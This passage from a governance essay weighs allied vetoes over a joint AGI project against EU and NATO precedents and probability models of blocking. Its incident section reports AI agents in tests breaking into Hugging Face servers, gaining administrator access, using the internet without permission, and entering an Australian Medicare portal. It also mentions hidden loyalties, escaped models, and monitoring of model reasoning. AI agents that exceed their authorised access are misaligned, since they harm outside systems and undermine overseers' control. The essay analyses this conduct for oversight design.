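These vetoes also had some benefit. The EU requires candidates to respect minorities, so Hungary's demand was relevant to the decision, unlike a demand for fighter aircraft. Ukraine might have changed its language rules more slowly, or not at all, if a majority vote had been enough to open the clusters. An ally could delay an AGI deployment in the same way, until the project fixed a safety problem that most members were willing to ignore.

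Hungary's objection to Ukraine's EU application also delayed Moldova's. Hungary did not object to Moldova's progress, but several governments were reluctant to separate the two applications. If an AGI project combined several decisions in one package, an ally that disliked one of them could delay them all.

### Ways round a single government

In December 2025 the EU got around Hungarian opposition to two important decisions. The first concerned about €210 billion in Russian central bank assets held in the EU. The sanctions freezing them lapsed every six months unless all 27 governments renewed them, so a single refusal could have released the money to Russia. On 12 December the Council froze the assets indefinitely, with no need for renewal, under Article 122, a treaty provision that allows emergency economic measures by qualified majority. Hungary and Slovakia voted against.

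A week later the leaders agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion for 2026 and 2027. The EU would borrow the money, and all 24 members other than Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic would bear the cost. But the plan required an amendment to the EU's long-term budget, which needed unanimity. Countries that took no part in the loan could therefore still delay it, and Hungary did so early in 2026 in a dispute over oil deliveries through the Druzhba pipeline.

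The leaders had first considered financing a loan with the frozen assets. Belgium objected because a Belgian company held most of the assets and Belgium feared that Russia would sue. The others might have been able to outvote Belgium, but they chose to borrow instead. Governments are often unwilling to impose a decision on the member that would bear most of the risk, even when the rules allow it. A small ally that hosted an AGI project's main data centre might have similar influence without a formal veto.

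These methods work when the willing governments have the money or can find another legal basis. Neither helped with Ukraine's membership talks, because no group of countries can admit a new member to the EU on behalf of the rest. Vadym Halaichuk, a Ukrainian member of parliament, told the Ukrainian news site Glavred that abolishing unanimity would itself need every government's agreement.

A method for getting around a holdout can also defeat a justified veto. When the EU used Article 122, Hungary lost the veto it had held under the sanctions rules, and its government called the move unlawful. Most member states thought the EU had a good reason. But if a US administration persuaded a majority of allies to reinterpret an emergency clause in an AGI treaty, it could override an ally that was right to object. An independent court could limit this danger, though perhaps not quickly enough in an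 emergency.

### What studies of speed can measure

Most political scientists who study how long the EU takes to pass laws use event-history analysis, which estimates how likely a pending proposal is to pass in a given month. The method can include proposals that have not yet passed, which an average of finished laws would leave out. A modest difference in the monthly rate can change the average wait by many months. In a hypothetical case where 4 per cent of pending proposals passed each month, the average wait would be 25 months. If 6 per cent passed, it would be about 17 months.

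Jonathan Golub applied this method to several hundred EU directives (laws that each member must put into effect nationally) in *In the Shadow of the Vote?* (1999). He found that proposals moved faster where a qualified majority could pass them, and slower where the European Parliament had a larger role. Ministers usually try to satisfy everyone even when they could vote, but the possibility of a vote (the "shadow" in the title) probably speeds agreement, because a minister who knows that the others can outvote him has more reason to compromise.

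In *Too Big to Run?* (2011), Robin Hertz and Dirk Leuffen studied EU laws from the mid-1970s to the mid-2000s and found that a larger membership slowed lawmaking. They attributed this partly to the greater effort of negotiating among more governments, which is consistent with Buchanan and Tullock's account of decision-making costs. Some new members were probably "absorbed" in the sense used in veto-player theory, meaning that they would block only changes that existing members would already block. But even a government that never blocks anything needs time to speak and to be consulted.

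The first result is harder to interpret because the EU did not assign its voting rules at random. It kept unanimity for subjects on which governments disagree strongly, such as taxation, and decisions on these might be slow under any rule. Miller and Vanberg also found more delay under unanimity in experiments that changed only the voting rule. Neither result gives a useful estimate of the delay in an emergency.

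Heidi Hardt's *Time to React* (2014) compares how quickly NATO, the EU, the African Union and the Organization of American States responded to crises. Hardt interviewed their officials and argued that informal relationships explain differences in speed that formal rules and resources do not. Ambassadors who know and trust one another can find out by telephone what each government will accept, then bring a proposal that is likely to pass. NATO similarly attributes its own speed to members consulting so often that they usually know one another's positions in advance.

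This suggests that having allied representatives work in the same building every day could reduce delay in an AGI project without taking away anyone's veto. But NATO's ambassadors knew one another just as well in early 2003 as in 2001, and they still could not settle the dispute over Turkey because their governments disagreed about a war. Trust also takes time to develop, and a project that began in a hurry might face its first crisis before its members trusted one another.

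All these studies start measuring when somebody makes a proposal or an organisation takes notice of a crisis, so, like the count of Security Council vetoes, they miss the ideas that officials drop because they expect a veto. Suppose the Commission has 100 possible measures, 60 easy and 40 controversial. Under unanimity it proposes only the easy ones, which take six months each. Under a qualified majority it proposes all 100, and the controversial ones take 18 months each. The average is then six months under unanimity and almost eleven under a qualified majority, so unanimity looks faster even though it has prevented 40 measures.

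The true cost of waiting could therefore be higher than the studies find, or lower if some of the missing proposals were the harmful kind that Hamilton hoped a veto would deter.

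## Which AGI decisions a veto would block and which it would delay

The effect of a foreign veto depends on the default, which is what an AGI project does while its members disagree. The table shows this effect for the four kinds of decision a project would face. The row on halting assumes that the treaty requires allied consent to stop.

| Decision | Default while members disagree | Who gains from delay | Time available | Effect of a foreign veto |
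|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceeding, such as starting a training run, deploying a model or releasing its weights | The project does not take the step | Governments that think the step is unsafe, and outside rivals | Weeks or months, less if a rival is close | Favours caution |
| Halting a run or withdrawing a model | The system keeps running | Whoever profits from the system or misuses it | Minutes to days | Favours continued risk |
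| Responding to an emergency | Officials do only what the rules already allow | The thief, the attacker or the escaped model | Minutes to days | Slows any response that governments have not authorised in advance |
| Changing the project's rules | The old rules stay in force | Governments that the old rules favour | Months or years | Blocks both a seizure of power and useful repairs |

The times for halting and emergencies come from incidents in 2026, and the others are rough guesses.

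### Starting and stopping

A veto over proceeding favours caution because the project needs consent to continue. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a similar default for a purely American project. Its board would have to approve several steps for each model by a supermajority, including the start of training, the later stage in which developers refine the model's behaviour, its use inside the project, and any new access to data or computer systems. Before each vote, the technical teams would present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the step is safe. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone will be able to write a watertight safety case for very advanced models before developers can train them, and therefore expects the project to pause. If allies voted at the same points, the United States could not avoid a vote by calling internal use of a model a test.

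But blocking a new step is not always the cautious choice. Suppose a deployed model has a known flaw and engineers have trained a replacement. If an ally vetoes the replacement, the flawed model stays in service unless the rules require the project to withdraw it anyway.

Requiring every government's consent to halt a project makes it harder to stop when there is real danger. Suppose nine governments control a project and judge its risks independently. Each has an 80 per cent chance of recognising a real danger in time and a 5 per cent chance of seeing a danger where there is none. If all nine must agree to stop the project, it will stop in only 13 per cent of dangerous cases. If any one of them can stop it, it will almost always stop when there is danger, but it will also stop 37 per cent of the time when there is none. If two must agree, false alarms fall to 7 per cent and the project still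 stops in more than 99 per cent of dangerous cases.

Hastings-Woodhouse would go further and let any member of the technical staff stop a run, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can halt it. The employee would go through a designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. The employee might have to justify the pause to internal auditors within an hour, and the board and a senior official would hear of a credible threat within several more hours. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, so a saboteur could stop work only briefly. In a joint project, allied governments would become involved only in deciding whether to continue the pause.

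Restarting a run is a decision to proceed, so a veto over it again favours caution. A project could let two members stop a run and require a larger group to restart it. But as with shutdown switches, a rule that makes restarting too hard can turn a short stop into a permanent one.

Rule changes are usually less urgent, and a veto over them preserves good and bad rules alike. Scher and colleagues want changes to their treaty to require agreement from only a few parties, so that it stays responsive. Giving eight allies vetoes would sacrifice some of that flexibility to protect against an American attempt to rewrite the rules.

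### Abuse that needs no vote

A veto applies only to proposals, and an official can misuse a system he already controls without proposing anything. Suppose the allies have approved a model that searches government records for foreign spies, and an official tells it to search for the president's critics instead. He hasn't started a training run, released weights or changed a rule, so the board has nothing to vote on and the allies' veto over proceeding can't stop him.

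If halting a model requires every member's consent, that rule may even help an official who is misusing the model. When an ally discovers the misuse and proposes to withdraw the model, the official's own government can refuse, so the searches continue while the board argues.

The developers could also add a hidden loyalty after the allies approve a training run. The allies would then have approved, in good faith, a different plan from the one the project carried out.

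The project could prevent some of this by requiring approval more often. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rule about new access, connecting the model to tax records would need a vote, but searching for new people in the records it already had would not. If the allies had to approve every search, they would make thousands of operational decisions and learn the names of American suspects, which no US administration would probably accept. A veto therefore works best against abuses that need a visible new step, such as connecting a model to weapons or amending the treaty.

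### How quickly events moved in 2026

Two incidents at OpenAI give some idea of how much time a project would have. In both, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) entered outside computer systems during the company's internal tests.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first entry by the company's agents into Hugging Face's production servers to 11 July. By the next day the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of servers. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's security staff received an alert about suspicious activity in their own systems on 19 July. They connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the first entry, and announced this the following day. By then Hugging Face had detected and stopped the agents, as OpenAI's first public statement (2026) acknowledges.

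One of OpenAI's teams had already seen signs in late May, when an agent exchanged messages and used the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not understand how significant this was, and the tests resumed.

For the most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company eventually wants shutdowns for severe problems to be fully automatic. A board of nine governments could hardly meet and agree within 30 minutes.

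OpenAI also claims that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. This may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring with hindsight from the same incident. Even if the claim is right, a vote on halting would have had to take place within about a day. NATO invoked its mutual-defence clause that quickly in 2001, but every government had seen the attacks on television. Here, eight cabinets would have had to assess a technical warning about agents in a test.

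News of the second incident travelled much more slowly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister released to the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It read some non-public files and created a small test file, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of runs. At 2.42 am on 10 September, it emailed an address for tips from the public. Officials noticed the email the next afternoon, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after OpenAI sent it.

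The whole process took 92 days, and a faster voting rule would have saved none of them. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, at least 29 more before it told anyone in Australia, and nine inside the Australian government. OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. In his *Press conference* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to both the delay and the use of a public mailbox. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's own systems had also missed the break-in, and that Albanese said investigators would examine why.

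Australia is one of the eight allies on MacAskill's list of founders, and it had access to OpenAI's leadership. Its deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, travelled to California in early September to discuss cooperation with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other technology leaders, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident about three weeks or more before the trip, but Australia does not seem to have learned of it any sooner through this contact.

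The American government may not have known much more about what agents were doing on its own websites. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used two Securities and Exchange Commission sites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways, though it found no break-in. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that Transluce, an independent AI research lab, found that agents that appeared to come from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site. Transluce found other activity aimed at federal and state agencies, which it could not always trace to OpenAI. American board members in a joint project might be as badly informed as the allies, because the information starts with engineers and automatic logs.

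Two incidents at one private company are a small sample. OpenAI had no treaty obligation to tell foreign governments anything, but a joint project probably would have one. The systems were also not AGI, and a more capable model might act faster or be harder to detect.

### What an ally could have vetoed

An ally could have vetoed almost nothing in either case without being told what was happening. An internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release drove most of the Hugging Face attack, so a rule that gave allies a say over deployment would not have covered it. In the Australian case, the task was to find published statistics on medical spending, and nobody would have thought that task important enough for a vote.

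Allies could have blocked the hacking test if the rules had required their consent for tests with reduced safeguards. But an ally that knew only what OpenAI's leaders knew would probably have approved it. OpenAI runs such tests to learn how dangerous a model is and what safeguards it needs before release, and it believed the test environment was secure.

A veto would have been more useful afterwards. OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models, and on 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold. An ally with a veto over restarting could have insisted on an independent investigation first, and would have needed time to read the results. OpenAI published its full technical account 36 days after it first admitted involvement. If a thirty-day review like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty had begun with that first admission, it would have ended six days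 before the account appeared.

A foreign veto therefore needs a duty to report. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that technical teams report at regular intervals, whenever they scale up training by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a dangerous ability on a set list. The ability level that triggers a report should be well below the one that triggers a pause, so that the board has some warning. A joint project could also send its most serious alerts to allied officers and its own engineers at the same time. The US State Department practises something similar in exercises that aim to deliver urgent warnings in under ten minutes.

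Staff who disagree with their managers need a separate way to raise objections. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a procedure like the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, where a panel of three, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews a technical objection. Someone else can present the case so that the employee stays anonymous. If allied experts sat on such a panel, they might hear about a problem that the project's director wanted to keep quiet.

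The veto could discourage reporting. If every report gives eight governments a chance to stop the work, engineers have a reason to decide that an odd result is not worth reporting. The rules could counter this by making the consequences of silence worse than those of a report. For example, permission for a training run might lapse automatically if the project failed to report a serious incident within a day. That would still depend on someone finding the incident, and a director who was deliberately abusing the system would have the most reason to prevent that. Inspectors who could examine the logs themselves would protect against him better than a duty to report.

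### How much progress fits into a delay

Suppose the length of task that the best AI systems can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles every four months (about 122 days). After a wait of *d* days, that length has grown by a factor of 2 to the power *d*/122. The table compares this with a doubling time of eight months.

| Length of wait | Growth if task length doubles every four months | Growth if it doubles every eight months |
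|---|---|---|
| 10 days, for a short consultation | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| 60 days, as under Intelsat's clause | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 83 days, from the Australian break-in to OpenAI's email | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 659 days, as long as Sweden waited to join NATO | about 40 | about 6.5 |

If a rival's systems could do ten-hour tasks at the start of a 60-day wait, at the faster rate they could do 14-hour tasks by the end. After a wait as long as Sweden's, they could do tasks of about 400 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work. The model awaiting approval would be obsolete by then, and the allies would have reviewed the safety of a system nobody wanted to use.

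This is only an illustration. The trend might slow, speed up or stop, and at half the rate the last figure would be about 6.5 instead of about 40. A system that can do tasks 40 times as long is not 40 times as useful or as dangerous. It might gain an important ability, such as breaking into a well-defended network, early in the wait or not at all.

The table also doesn't show who makes the progress. A wait hurts the project most if its training stops while rivals continue, but if a treaty makes everyone stop, there may be little progress to miss. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A 60-day wait would use up a third of that lead, and a wait as long as Sweden's would last more than three times as long as the lead.

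A deadline in calendar days becomes less strict as progress speeds up. If the doubling time for AI task length fell to two months, a 60-day wait would span a full doubling. Aarne and Petrie similarly say that their expiring rules for AI chips may need shorter lifetimes if AI develops so fast that the rules require frequent updates. An AGI treaty could require its members to shorten the allies' review periods when progress accelerates, but allies would then have to judge more capable models in less time.

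### When allies judge wrongly

Allies with full and timely information will still make mistakes. Suppose each of eight allies objects to 5 per cent of sound decisions and 30 per cent of abusive ones. If they judge independently, the share of each kind that is blocked depends heavily on how many objections a block requires.

| Objections that block a decision | Sound decisions blocked, per cent | Abusive decisions blocked, per cent |
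|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 94 |
| 2 | 6 | 74 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 45 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 19 |

If every ally has a veto, hardly any abuse gets through, but the project loses a third of its sound decisions. Requiring two objections blocks far fewer sound decisions and still stops about three quarters of the abuses. The last row corresponds to MacAskill's test for founders, under which any four allies can block the United States. Such a rule would almost never block a sound decision, but it would stop only 19 per cent of abuses, fewer than a single ally with a veto would stop alone.

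The best number of objections to require for blocking a decision depends on how much harm an abuse does. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the project considers 98 sound major decisions and two abusive ones. Requiring two objections is better than requiring three if an abuse does more than about 8.5 times as much harm as the loss of a sound decision. Requiring one is better than requiring two only if an abuse does at least about 70 times as much harm. Giving each ally a veto could therefore be justified for the few decisions that would make a permanent seizure of power possible, but hardly for budgets or ordinary deployments.

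A director can resubmit a blocked proposal. If the board meets monthly and the allies judge afresh each time, a sound proposal that any one ally can block will pass after about one and a half attempts on average, so the veto delays it by about half a month. But an abusive proposal with a 6 per cent chance of passing each time would have about an even chance of passing within a year if the director kept resubmitting it. Real allies would remember what they had found and look harder the next time, so the even chance is an overestimate. Still, a project might want to limit how often a director can resubmit an unchanged proposal.

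The allies would probably not judge independently, because several already share intelligence with the United States and one another. If all eight relied on the same American briefing and always reached the same conclusion, they would block 5 per cent of sound decisions and 30 per cent of abuses whether the rules required one objection or four. Seven of the eight vetoes would then add nothing. An American official could deceive all eight allies by falsifying one document, and a rival could make them all block a sound decision by planting one convincing false report.

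Shared pressure would also weaken the check. Suppose American tariff threats silence five of the eight allies, and the other three detect abuses at the same rate as before. If one objection is enough, they would stop 66 per cent of abuses instead of 94 per cent. If two are necessary, they would stop 22 per cent instead of 74 per cent, and if four are necessary, they could stop none. A rule that requires several objections therefore makes protection against abuse depend on several allies being willing to defy Washington together.

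### The unilateralist's curse

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) study a closely related problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When each of several well-meaning people can take an action alone, whether it happens depends on whoever rates it most highly. The more people there are, the more likely one of them is to overestimate the action's value and go ahead, even if the others have correctly decided against it.

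Releasing a model's weights would be an action of this kind if each of nine founders held a complete copy. If each had a 5 per cent chance of judging a dangerous release safe, at least one would release the weights 37 per cent of the time. Requiring everyone's consent nearly removes the problem, because all nine would have to make the same mistake.

But a veto creates the opposite problem. When any ally can block a decision, it passes only if the ally who thinks worst of it accepts it, so too many sound decisions fail. The 34 per cent in the table is an example. The curse applies to any action a member can take alone, so a shutdown switch that any founder can use would lead to too many shutdowns, just as nine full copies of the weights would lead to too many releases.

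Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a principle of conformity, under which people who could act alone give weight to the judgement of others in the same position. An ally that is the only objector should therefore ask why seven other governments saw nothing wrong. It may have misunderstood the proposal, but it may also be the only one that has found evidence of an abuse, in which case deferring to the majority would let the abuse go ahead.

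One way to follow the principle is to share information and reasons before anyone acts. The allies could examine a proposal separately, to avoid copying one another's mistakes, and then compare their findings before voting. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act as a bloc with a single vote on new rules for AI chips, which would require such a discussion. If four objections were needed to block a decision, and an ally with real evidence of abuse could always convince three others, the allies would stop 94 per cent of abuses, as many as if each had its own veto. Mistaken objections would rest on weaker evidence and would more often fail to persuade. However, an ally might refuse to reveal how it had obtained its evidence, and the discussion would take time. Allies could find that time before a release of weights, but not while agents were spreading through a company's servers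 within a day.
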